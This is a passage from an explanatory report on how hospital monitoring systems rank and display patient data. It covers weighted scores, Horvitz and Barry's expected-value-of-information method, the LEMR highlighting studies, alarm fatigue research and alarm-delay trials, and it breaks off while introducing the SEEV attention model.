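Systems often apply criteria in a strict order because staff can understand and check it. The Philips central station sorts alarms by colour and then by how recent they are, and ICUGuardian withholds a warning about a treatment that is already running, whatever else has changed. Ranking strictly by threat also ensures that a lethal value stays above any number of minor abnormalities. However, a danger that someone is already treating stays at the top for as long as it lasts.

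A weighted sum lets every criterion count:

score = *w*₁ × threat + *w*₂ × trend + *w*₃ × review

The weights add up to 1 and express how much the designer cares about each criterion. Here are two sets that a reasonable committee might choose:

| Weights (threat, trend, review) | Potassium | Heart rate | Lactate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.610 | 0.545 | 0.580 | Potassium, lactate, heart rate |
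| 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.580 | 0.570 | Heart rate, lactate, potassium |

Moving a tenth of the total weight away from threat reverses the whole order. So does lowering the weight for threat from 0.52 to 0.48 and raising the other two from 0.22 and 0.26 to 0.24 and 0.28. A screen with room for only two values would omit the heart rate if threat were weighted at 0.52, and the potassium if it were weighted at 0.48. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show which of those weights is right.

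The scales matter as much as the weights and are easier to overlook. The heart rate has a trend score of 1.0 because the designer gave the maximum score to a departure of 6.4 standard deviations. If the maximum required a departure of 10, the heart rate's trend score would be 0.64 and the potassium's 0.19. With the second set of weights unchanged, the heart rate would then fall from first to last, and the lactate would come first.

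Designers can combine the two rules, as NEWS2 does by setting a separate response for a score of 3 in any single parameter. A display could rank values by a weighted sum but reserve the top place for any immediately dangerous value that nobody is treating.

### Ranking by the harm that a look would avert

Both rules leave out the reason for showing a doctor anything, which is that the doctor might do something different. A third rule ranks each value by the harm that a doctor could avert by looking at it now:

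benefit of looking now = *c* × (*h*_later − *h*_now)

Here *c* is the probability that looking will change the patient's care. The *h*s are the probabilities of death or permanent injury if that change comes at the next routine review, say in two hours, or comes now. With invented figures again:

| Parameter | Chance that looking changes care | Reduction in risk if care changes now | Serious harms averted per 1,000 such patients |
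|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 50% | 4 percentage points | 20 |
| Heart rate | 20% | 3 percentage points | 6 |
| Potassium | 5% | 10 percentage points | 5 |

The potassium is the most dangerous of the three but comes last because treatment for it is already under way. The three criteria still matter, but they no longer need separate weights. Threat affects how much harm a delay would do, past review lowers the chance that another look will change anything, and a departure from trend makes it more likely that something new is wrong.

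This order changes as easily as the others. If the chance that looking at the potassium changes care were 7% rather than 5%, the potassium would move above the heart rate. If the doctor had started the treatment hours ago and forgotten to order a repeat test, the chance might be 25%, and the potassium would come first. But these numbers describe events, so a hospital could check some of them, for example by counting how often doctors changed a patient's treatment after opening a raised lactate result. It could not check the weight for "trend" this way, because no record shows what the correct weight is.

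The formula also treats the value of seeing each measurement as independent of the others, which it isn't. Once the doctor has seen the lactate and called a surgeon, the heart rate may add little. If the doctor has seen neither measurement, seeing both may be worth far more than the sum of their separate values.

### How mission control chose what to show

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a version of this rule that can handle such combinations. It was for NASA's mission control in Houston, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. An engineer who noticed a problem while an engine was firing had to decide quickly whether to let it continue, which could destroy the spacecraft, or stop it, which if done too soon could leave the spacecraft to ditch in the ocean. The existing display crowded the readings of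 every engine onto one screen, and engineers had to request separate screens to see trends.

The method needs a model that estimates the probability of each possible fault *H* from whatever evidence it receives, and a utility *u* for each combination of action and fault, meaning a number for how good the result would be. For a set of displayed data *E*, the best action is:

*A*(*E*) = the action *A* that maximises Σⱼ *p*(*H*ⱼ | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*ⱼ)

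The computer has all the data, including data that aren't on the screen, so it can judge how good that action really is. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the improvement from adding an item *e* to the display:

EVRI = Σⱼ *p*(*H*ⱼ | all data) × [*u*(*A*(*E* + *e*), *H*ⱼ) − *u*(*A*(*E*), *H*ⱼ)]

If the new item wouldn't change the action, its EVRI is zero.

The method can be tried on the bowel surgery patient. Suppose that he either has a complication, such as a leak, or has none, and that the doctor can call a surgeon now or check again in four hours. The table gives invented amounts of harm, which count as negative utility:

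| Action | Complication | No complication |
|---|---|---|
| Call the surgeon now | 10 | 2 |
| Check again in four hours | 30 | 0 |

Calling is the better choice if the probability of a complication is above 2 / 22, or 9.1%. Suppose the screen shows only his current vital signs, without his baselines. The estimated probability is then 5%, so the doctor waits. If the screen also shows the lactate, the estimate is 15%, so the doctor calls. The estimate from the full record is 20%, which gives waiting an expected harm of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and calling an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The EVRI of the lactate is the difference, 2.4.

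The potassium has an EVRI of zero because it doesn't affect whether to call the surgeon and a doctor is already treating it. The baseline heart rate would have a positive EVRI on its own, but its EVRI is also zero once the lactate is on the screen, because the doctor will call the surgeon anyway.

Checking one item at a time can miss items that matter only in combination. For example, the lactate and the baseline heart rate might each raise the probability to 8% alone, but to 15% together. Each has an EVRI of zero by itself, so a system that tested them separately would show neither. A full search would have to try every combination of items, about 6 × 10³² for a record with 109 items. Horvitz and Barry suggest shortcuts, such as looking only a step or two ahead or testing predefined clusters of related data. In a hospital, heart rate, blood pressure and lactate would be an obvious cluster.

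Reading takes time, and a delay can make the outcome worse. A second measure, the net expected value of revealed information, accounts for this by making utility depend on how long the display takes to read. Extra data can then have a negative value, even if every item is accurate and relevant.

EVRI also assumes that the person at the screen will draw the right conclusion. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) instead uses the probability that a particular kind of user will take each action after seeing the data, so the best display depends on who is looking at it. Suppose that a junior doctor who sees the lactate has a 60% chance of calling the surgeon, and that showing the baseline heart rate as well raises this to 90%. Showing the heart rate is then worth 0.3 × 2.4, or 0.72, for the junior doctor, but nothing for an expert who would have called anyway.

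The NASA project, Vista, put parts of this into practice. The version that entered service in 1993 listed possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility. Vista's main display kept each engine system in a fixed place and expanded its panel when the data suggested a problem, so engineers didn't have to hunt for information that had moved. A prototype of the next version used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour, which Horvitz and Barry call more conservative than removing data from the screen. They also let users open any information by hand. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but not whether either group made better or faster decisions.

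### What the method needs and hospitals rarely have

Because people had designed every part of the shuttle's engine, experts could say how each failure would affect each pressure and temperature sensor, and how the sensors themselves tended to fail. Nobody has a comparable model of a man with two chronic diseases, a new surgical join in his bowel and six drugs in his blood. A warning score such as eCARTv5 estimates the probability that a patient will deteriorate, but the shuttle method would need the probability of each cause, because a leak, a bleed and a failing kidney call for different actions.

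An incomplete model is especially dangerous here because it affects what the doctor sees. If the model had no entry for a bowel leak, it might calculate that the lactate value could never change the best action, and the display would leave out the result that could have shown the doctor what the model had missed. Horvitz and Barry wanted future versions to estimate how reliable their conclusions were and to detect when a person was likely to understand the problem better.

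Hospitals would also need utilities for every action at every delay. For the Shuttle, an expert estimated how the chance of an explosion grew with each moment an engine kept firing after a propellant failure. Experts may be able to make similar estimates in emergency medicine. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, proposed asking them directly how much worse an outcome becomes with delay, rather than modelling every step of the patient's decline. Their example was decisions about sorting and transporting injured patients. A general ward involves many more kinds of decision, and doctors may disagree about how to weigh a needless scan against a small risk of death.

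Another component is the model of the user. For Vista, instructors took the expert's model of the engine and removed the connections that trainees usually didn't know about. Horvitz and Barry still worried about the effort involved, and they preferred EVRI for live monitoring because only experts made those decisions. On a hospital ward at night, though, the person at the screen is often the least experienced doctor in the building. The user may also have information that the software lacks, such as how the patient looked five minutes ago.

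### Learning from what doctors look up

If a hospital can't specify utilities, it can still observe which data its doctors use. The Learning Electronic Medical Record (LEMR), a research system from the University of Pittsburgh, predicts which items a doctor will look for and highlights them. Nobody has to set weights for threat, trend or review, because the system learns from doctors who have presumably already balanced these factors.

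The main alternative at the time was hand-written rules. King, Cooper and colleagues (2015), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Prototype*, cite a rule-based intensive care display called AWARE, which reduced errors and the time doctors took to assess patients with a suspected acute bleed. But they argue that rules are slow to write and fit poorly when a patient has several diseases or an unusual form of one.

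In the first test, one doctor on the research team reviewed 59 intensive care cases and moved the relevant laboratory tests into a panel at the top of the screen. The researchers then trained logistic regression models to predict the doctor's choices for 21 tests, with an average AUC of 0.73. The AUC was 0.92 for total bilirubin but only 0.52 for potassium, barely better than guessing. It was 0.83 for lactate, but the doctor had picked lactate in only two cases.

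In the best-known LEMR study, from 2019, King and colleagues had intensive care doctors tick the items they would want for morning rounds. For training, 11 doctors reviewed 178 cases, reading each record up to 8 a.m. on a random day and then the next 24 hours of data. The researchers had enough ticks to build models for 80 of the 865 possible items, and kept the 25 best-performing models. The models used trends as well as current values, but not doctors' notes.

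Twelve doctors then tested the system on 18 new patients, with four doctors reviewing each patient in each version of the display. Recall was 77% for the items with a model, but precision was only 52%, although each of the 25 models had needed at least 67% precision on the training cases to be selected. Some of the drop was predictable, because choosing the best 25 of 80 models on a small set of cases favors those that scored well by chance.

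The study compared three versions of the screen:

| Version | Average time to prepare |
|---|---|
| All data, no highlighting | 140 seconds |
| All data, relevant items highlighted | 146 seconds |
| Only the highlighted items | 115 seconds |

Highlighting saved no time when the other data stayed on the screen. Hiding the other data saved 25 seconds, a difference that is significant only by a lenient standard (*p* = 0.09).

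After presenting a patient from the reduced screen, the doctor saw the hidden data, could revise the presentation, and rated how much the revision would have affected care. In 33 of the 72 reviews the doctor changed nothing. Of the revisions, 6 had no impact, 20 had a minor impact and 13 had a major impact. The paper's headline figure is that missed items had no more than a minor impact in about 82% of cases. A major impact in the other 18% affects a lot of patients for a system that saved time only by hiding data. King and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a working version ever to hide information completely.

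### Later tests

Ticking boxes takes too long for everyday work, so the Pittsburgh team tried eye tracking. A cheap device made for computer games recorded where doctors looked, and an item counted as relevant if a doctor's gaze rested on it for at least a quarter of a second. The team trained 68 pairs of models on the same 134 cases, using ticks for one model in each pair and gaze for the other. It then tested how well both models predicted the ticks of doctors reviewing new cases.

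Overall, the two kinds of model performed about equally well, and the team concluded that eye tracking was a promising substitute. But the comparison was with a weak standard. On the new cases, 27 of the 68 models trained on ticks had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The results for the three values from the example were not impressive either:

| Parameter | AUC, trained on ticks | AUC, trained on gaze |
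|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Potassium | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Heart rate | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A low AUC matters less for a value that doctors want in nearly every review. Doctors ticked blood pressure in 61 of the 68 test reviews, so a system could always show it. Lactate is harder because doctors ticked it in only 11, and a system that highlights it at the wrong times is little help.

Doctors disagree about what is relevant. Some of the 11 doctors ticked a clearly larger share of the available items than others. When the team gave each doctor a partly separate model, the AUC across 73 items rose from 0.75 to 0.81, and the predicted probabilities became more accurate. The system then matches each doctor's choices better, but two doctors could open the same patient's record and see different values highlighted.

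Other groups have learned what to display from doctors' activity in ordinary record systems. *Improving information retrieval from electronic health records using dynamic and multi-collaborative filtering* describes a method, similar to online shops' recommendations, that predicts the next item a doctor will look up from the doctor's previous searches and from similarities among doctors, patients and items. On records from Indiana, its first suggestion was right in 24.7% of test cases, and its first five included the right item in 46.7%. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes*, used logs of record use to learn which old notes emergency doctors need while writing a new one. In a small user study, several clinicians found relevant information more efficiently with this method.

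LEMR seems never to have been used on working wards. The publication list in King (2025), *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to December 2025, includes several more studies of the system but no trial in live care. King's later work includes a voice assistant that prompts intensive care teams about evidence-based practices during rounds. Its prompts start from what the evidence recommends rather than from what doctors usually look up.

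### Should a display show what doctors seek or what they need?

A weakness of LEMR is that it learns what clinicians look for, which may not be what they should see. If doctors on a ward seldom open a lactate result when a patient looks well, a model trained on their habits will seldom highlight lactate for such patients. The man with the leaking bowel is alert and looks fairly well, so the model might not highlight his lactate. The outlier system of Hauskrecht and colleagues has the same weakness, since it does not flag a mistake that is common enough.

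Continuous learning could make this worse. Suppose that doctors look at an item in 60% of cases when it is highlighted and 30% when it isn't, and that the system highlights any item with a predicted probability of being looked at above 50%. The system will then keep highlighting the items it highlighted at first and never add others. Its predictions will be correct, but they will reflect the highlighting rather than what the patient needs. Eye tracking adds a further problem, because a doctor may look at a number only because it is red.

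King and colleagues argued in 2015 that the combined knowledge of many doctors can be better than that of any one doctor, and that a doctor who rarely sees a certain kind of patient could benefit from seeing what a more experienced colleague would have checked. Having highly experienced doctors do the initial training could strengthen this effect.

This answers the worry about individual ignorance well, since a junior doctor who has never seen a bowel leak would be better off with a senior surgeon's habits than with none. It doesn't help with oversights that doctors share, because averaging many opinions removes only the errors that differ between doctors. The 2019 study also didn't follow the advice about experience, as the doctors who trained its models had spent an average of 1.8 years in intensive care.

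The tests can't answer this question, because precision and recall in these studies measure how well a model agrees with what other doctors ticked. A model that highlighted a vital result nobody had ticked would have lower precision. The ratings of impact come closer to measuring what patients need, but they came from the same doctors who had prepared the presentations. If a doctor didn't recognise that a hidden value was important, the study recorded no revision and counted the case as a success.

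Doctors in the usability tests worried that people would rely on the highlights and stop reading the rest. King and colleagues called this "a key concern", and by 2019 they were studying whether highlighting makes doctors overlook relevant data that isn't highlighted.

Predictions of what doctors will look up might be more useful the other way round. There is little point in highlighting a value that the doctor was about to check anyway. If *v* is the probability that the doctor will look without any prompting, then:

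benefit of highlighting = (1 − *v*) × benefit of looking now

This requires the user model that Horvitz and Barry found laborious to build, though a system like LEMR could supply part of it. Suppose that, without highlighting, doctors reviewing the bowel surgery patient would check the potassium 90% of the time, the heart rate 80% and the lactate 40%. Using the earlier estimates of harm averted, highlighting would prevent 0.5 serious harms per 1,000 such patients for the potassium, 1.2 for the heart rate and 12 for the lactate. LEMR, which highlights what doctors are most likely to want, would rank the three in the opposite order.

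## What happens when most alarms need no action?

A monitoring system can rank alarms correctly and still fail if nurses no longer respond to them. In alarm fatigue, clinicians respond more slowly or not at all to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the US press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor raised several low heart rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

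### How many alarms a unit produces

Drew and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes from those two beds alone.

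A few patients caused a large share of the alarms. One had a persistently irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, while the alarm's upper limit was 130. The staff already knew about both conditions, but the monitor produced more than 30,000 alarms for them in six days, or 211 an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody did.

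Newer counts are somewhat lower. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) analysed monitor logs from a Berlin hospital between November 2020 and March 2021. Two ordinary intensive care units averaged 122 alarms per bed per day, and two temporary COVID-19 units averaged 151. About 11 of the 122 were red alarms, the highest priority. The logs left out ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines, so nurses heard more alarms than these counts show. *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* describes a children's hospital project that cut alarms from 178 to 97 per bed per day over ten years by tailoring the settings to each patient.

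*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 oxygen saturation alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, with a median of 9,993 per baby over the whole period of monitoring. Most of these alarms (87%) lasted 30 seconds or less, so many would have ended before a nurse could reach the cot.

These counts don't show whether hospitals have become quieter since 2013, because the hospitals in San Francisco and Berlin used monitors from different manufacturers and each decided which problems should make a sound.

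### Why "false" and "non-actionable" differ

An alarm is false if the patient isn't in the condition the monitor indicates. For example, when a patient brushes their teeth, the movement can disturb the heart signal enough that it looks like a lethal rhythm. An alarm is non-actionable if it doesn't call for a clinical response, even if the measurement was right.

Bonafide and colleagues measured both at a US children's hospital. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), they mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 40 children for a total of 210 hours. An alarm counted as actionable if it was true and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. These are the results for alarms about the patient's condition, leaving out equipment faults:

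| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| False | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| True but non-actionable | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

Most of the intensive care alarms were true but needed no action. Among heart rate alarms, 95% were true and 1% needed action. Better sensors would have removed the false alarms, but only different limits or a delay before the alarm sounded could have removed the true ones that needed no action.

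Four nurse scientists in San Francisco checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against all the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for a slow rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most recording channels, caused 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

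A true rhythm alarm often needed no treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the length at which guidelines support drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

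### Why published percentages are hard to compare

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms in older studies were non-actionable or clinically irrelevant. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how researchers counted these alarms.

The reported share of true alarms depends partly on the choice of denominator. The review *From perception to response* describes a wearable system that sent 972 notifications, of which 878 were technical and 94 were about the patient's condition. Reviewers judged 33 of the 94 to be true and 41 false, and couldn't decide about 20. True notifications therefore made up 3% of the total, 35% of those about the patient's condition, or 45% of those the reviewers could classify.

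The choice of category also affects the percentage reported. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises Lawless's one-week count of alarms in an intensive care unit. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5% led to a change in treatment. A reader could fairly quote this study as finding that 68% of alarms were false or that over 94% were unimportant.

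Researchers also disagree about what counts as action. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) devised rules for classifying millions of alarms from hospital records in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Under these rules, changing breathing support or medication counts as action, but examining the patient, changing an alarm limit or repositioning a sensor does not. If a nurse calls a doctor to the bedside after an alarm and the doctor decides to watch and wait, the alarm is actionable under the video study's definition but not under these rules.

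Some "non-actionable" alarms do require action. Both definitions class alarms for a loose or noisy sensor as non-actionable, but such a sensor can stop the monitor from detecting dangerous heart rhythms.

### People match their responses to an alarm's reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the classic laboratory study of unreliable alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and sounds from aircraft cockpits.

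About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on this research, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

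Matching seems sensible but is usually a poor strategy. If a person can't tell true alarms from false ones, responding to 25% of all alarms means responding to only 25% of the true ones. Suppose that responding to a true alarm is worth 10 points and responding to a false one costs 1 point. Over 100 alarms, of which 25 are true, the three strategies would score:

- always respond: 25 × 10 − 75 × 1 = 175
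- match: a quarter of that, or about 44
- never respond: 0

If alarms were less reliable or responding took more time and effort, the best strategy could be to ignore them all. Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability always produces a result between those of answering every alarm and answering none, so it can't outperform the better of those two strategies.

If nurses on the children's ward had responded to only 1% of alarms, the same share that were actionable, and had no other information to guide them, they would have missed 99% of the children who needed help. But nurses also know the patient and the type of alarm, and often what happened the last time it sounded. The experiment shows how people respond to alarms they can't tell apart, whereas nurses can partly tell hospital alarms apart.

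### How quickly nurses respond

The video study timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

Bonafide and colleagues then compared the response times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The modelled times are statistical estimates based on all the responses.

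| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: observed median | Intensive care: modelled time | Ward: observed median | Ward: modelled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled times rise steadily in both places, as we would expect from alarm fatigue, but the observed ward times do not. The median was shortest after 80 or more alarms. The modelled time for that group is long because a quarter of the responses took at least 58 minutes. The group had only 58 alarms, so a few hours of slow responses could have had a large effect.

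Bonafide and colleagues don't claim that the earlier alarms caused the delays. Their study couldn't show this because it had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse may respond slowly because a very sick patient next door needs attention, or because she has already checked the same child six times that morning, found a loose sensor each time and reasonably concluded that the seventh alarm had the same cause. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

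The same group's larger study filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015, and adjusted for several other factors. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Other factors did:

| Factor | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other: 10.4 min |
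| Nurse's workload | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under one year: 4.4 min | One year or more: 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarms from this patient | Some needed intervention: 5.5 min | None did: 10.7 min |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |

Together, the two studies only weakly support the idea that frequent alarms over two hours slow a nurse's responses. Alarm fatigue could still build up over years, which would explain why new nurses respond faster. A simpler possible explanation is that experienced nurses are better at guessing which alarms can wait.

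Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the larger study were actionable, about one every 11 hours of filming. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded to these in under a minute on average and interprets this as a sign that they were good at predicting which alarms mattered.

That is reassuring, but the result may partly reflect how actionable alarms are defined. An alarm is clearly actionable if a nurse arrives within a minute, finds a child short of oxygen and helps. If she arrives after ten minutes and the child has recovered, reviewers may well call the same alarm non-actionable. The first study's definition partly reduces this problem by including situations in which staff should have acted, but reviewers still have to recognise them on video.

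It is similarly hard to establish cause from surveys. Staff in the Berlin COVID-19 units reported more alarm fatigue and heard more alarms than staff in the ordinary units. But they were also working in a pandemic with many dying patients, and two of the five clinicians Wunderlich and colleagues interviewed said only about a third of the staff had intensive care experience. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is still unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

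### Waiting before sounding an alarm

Hospitals have still tried to reduce alarms, and it isn't hard to do. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, reprogrammed the monitors in a paediatric intensive care unit and a cardiac ward at Stanford's children's hospital. The new rules made the monitor wait before sounding an alarm for low oxygen saturation, with a shorter wait for a lower reading. An earlier poster on the project, Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, lists delays that include:

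| Oxygen saturation | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
| Below 60% | None |

Staff chose the settings for each child because some children with heart defects have a target oxygen saturation of only 75–85%. The seven-second fall to 70% in the Texas log would not have set off an audible alarm under the delays in the table.

The median number of alarms per monitored patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% on the cardiac ward, and the reduction lasted for at least two years. The averages on the poster fell less, by about two-thirds in each unit (from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care and from 25.7 to 8.7 on the ward). Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, but families didn't report better sleep.

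In intensive care, about 40% of the fall in alarms came from new limits for breathing rate rather than from the delays. The poster gives these limits as 0 and 100 breaths per minute, with a separate alarm if the child almost stopped breathing. Few children ever reach 100, so the new upper limit removes nearly every warning of fast breathing. The monitor would stay silent, for example, if a child's rate climbed from 30 to 70. This change is riskier than the delays, which postpone an alarm by a minute at most.

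Yang and colleagues found no increase in rapid response calls, emergency transfers or codes (calls for a cardiac or respiratory arrest). Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a summary of the study, also reports no increase in deaths. These outcomes don't measure missed events. A child whose low saturation went unnoticed for ten minutes and then recovered wouldn't appear in any of them. Rapid response calls could even fall if staff missed more, because someone has to notice a problem before making the call.

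The study was also too small to rule out a moderate increase in harm. According to the poster, the researchers compared codes in the years before and after the change. Suppose the units normally had one code per 1,000 monitored patient-days. With about 2,000 monitored patient-days every four weeks, they would have about 26 codes a year. If the new settings had raised the true rate by half, to 39 a year, the comparison would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant increase. The pandemic may also have changed which children were in the units, because the first alarm counts came from the summer of 2019 and the second from the autumn of 2020.

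Another project reduced notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day by changing the alarm rules and the way staff worked. It silenced the alarms in patients' rooms but still sent them to staff. Philips (2026) reports no change in emergency team calls or intensive care transfers. The project ran for three and a half years, which makes changes in rare events easier to detect, but both measures also depend on someone noticing that a patient is ill.

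### Comparing three kinds of alarm for patients at home

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), a study from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, compared three types of alarm using recordings from the same 526 acutely ill people, who received hospital care at home. The first type used fixed limits for heart rate and breathing rate, and also detected falls. The second used the National Early Warning Score. The third used a machine-learning model to detect unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity.

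An alarm counted as useful if the record showed a change in the patient's care. The table lists alarms per 100 patient-days, converted from the published hourly rates, and estimates useful alarms by multiplying those figures by precision. The last column shows how well each type of alarm identified a combined set of safety events.

| Type of alarm | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Precision | Useful alarms per 100 patient-days | AUC for safety events |
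|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 317 | 7.3% | 23 | 0.557 |
| Early warning score | 12 | 24.7% | 3 | 0.578 |
| Machine learning | 77 | 18.1% | 14 | 0.656 |

The early warning score had the highest precision and the fewest alarms, but it produced only about an eighth as many useful alarms as the fixed limits. The machine-learning model kept about 60% of the useful alarms and removed nearly 80% of the useless ones. The true loss may be smaller, because several alarms can relate to one event and a patient needs only one of them. None of the three was good at identifying safety events.

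Unlike the Stanford project, this study measured sensitivity, which accounts for events that an alarm type failed to flag. It couldn't show whether missed events would rise after a hospital switched systems, because the researchers analysed old recordings and nobody's care changed. The comparison may also favour the fixed limits. If clinicians received those alarms at the time and changed a patient's care because of one, the study credited the alarm for a decision it had prompted. The other two types had no chance to prompt decisions. Biofourmis, a company that sells remote monitoring technology, funded the work.

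### Can a non-actionable alarm be an early warning?

Some nurses see value in alarms that need no action, which these percentages don't capture. *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (van de Ruit, 2025), a master's thesis from a Rotterdam children's hospital, includes interviews with four nurses. They said that repeated alarms made them less responsive, though they always responded to red ones. They also said that an alarm needing no action could be an early sign of one that would need it, and that several in a short time could be meaningful even if none was on its own. They had little confidence in software that would send only the actionable alarms to their phones.

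The thesis also tested such software, and the results support their caution. Of the alarms from 26 children, 13% were actionable. The best model identified 36% to 48% of the actionable alarms and correctly dismissed 51% to 70% of the others, which is close to guessing. Vital signs in the minutes before the two kinds of alarm looked similar. A larger dataset might give better results. Van de Ruit also had to work out from old records which alarms were actionable. The test judged each alarm separately, so it doesn't show whether a cluster of alarms predicts trouble.

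The objection is medically plausible. A patient who has five short runs of ventricular tachycardia overnight may need no treatment, but a cardiologist would want to know about all five. Under the Stanford delays, a child whose oxygen saturation fell to 75% for 20 seconds every few minutes might never set off an alarm, even though the pattern is worrying.

But an alarm can carry some information and still not be worth sounding. Suppose an event that needs treatment follows 2% of non-actionable alarms within an hour, compared with 1% of hours without an alarm. The alarm doubles the estimated risk, but interrupting a nurse 50 times to give one early warning is hard to justify. Showing the same information silently on a screen is much less disruptive, so it can be worth doing even when few of the warnings come true.

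A monitor could therefore record each brief fall in saturation silently, show how many occurred in the past hour, and sound an alarm if there were too many. Someone would still have to look at the screen. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that reducing alarms is not enough if important signals arrive late or nurses have to do more of the monitoring themselves.

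Before silencing any brief alarms, hospitals could use their own alarm logs to find out how often clusters of them came before an emergency. They would first need to start saving the logs. In Berlin, the central station kept them for only 90 days, so Klopfenstein and colleagues had to copy them regularly onto a USB stick.

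## How can a display draw attention to the wrong parameter?

A value that a monitoring system shows without sound helps a patient only if someone looks at it. Where clinicians look depends partly on the danger to the patient, but also on flashing, habit and convenient positioning, which can lead them to overlook the parameter that matters most.

### Why people look where they do

Christopher Wickens, who studied how pilots divide their attention, worked with colleagues on a model that predicts where a person will look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value (SEEV). Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula:

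P(looking at an area) = *s* × *S* − *ef* × *EF* + *ex* × *EX* + *v* × *V*

The capital letters describe the display and the situation. The small letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects the viewer. Gore and colleagues built the model into NASA software that simulates pilots, and scored the factors like this:

- Salience (*S*) belongs to an event, not to a place on the screen. It runs from 1, for a change that makes nothing brighter, to 4, for repeated flashing.
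- Effort (*EF*) is the angle between the area and the point where the person is looking now, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (*EX*) depends on how often the information in the area changes, from 0 for never to 1 for often.
- Value (*V*) depends on how important the person's tasks are and how relevant the area is to each of them.

In this hypothetical example, the surgical patient whose breathing rate has climbed to 26 now has a heart rate of 101, and that reading flashes because the limit is 100. An unopened lactate result is on a computer behind the nurse. The scores below are invented. All the weights are 1, and salience is divided by 4 to put it on the same scale as the rest.

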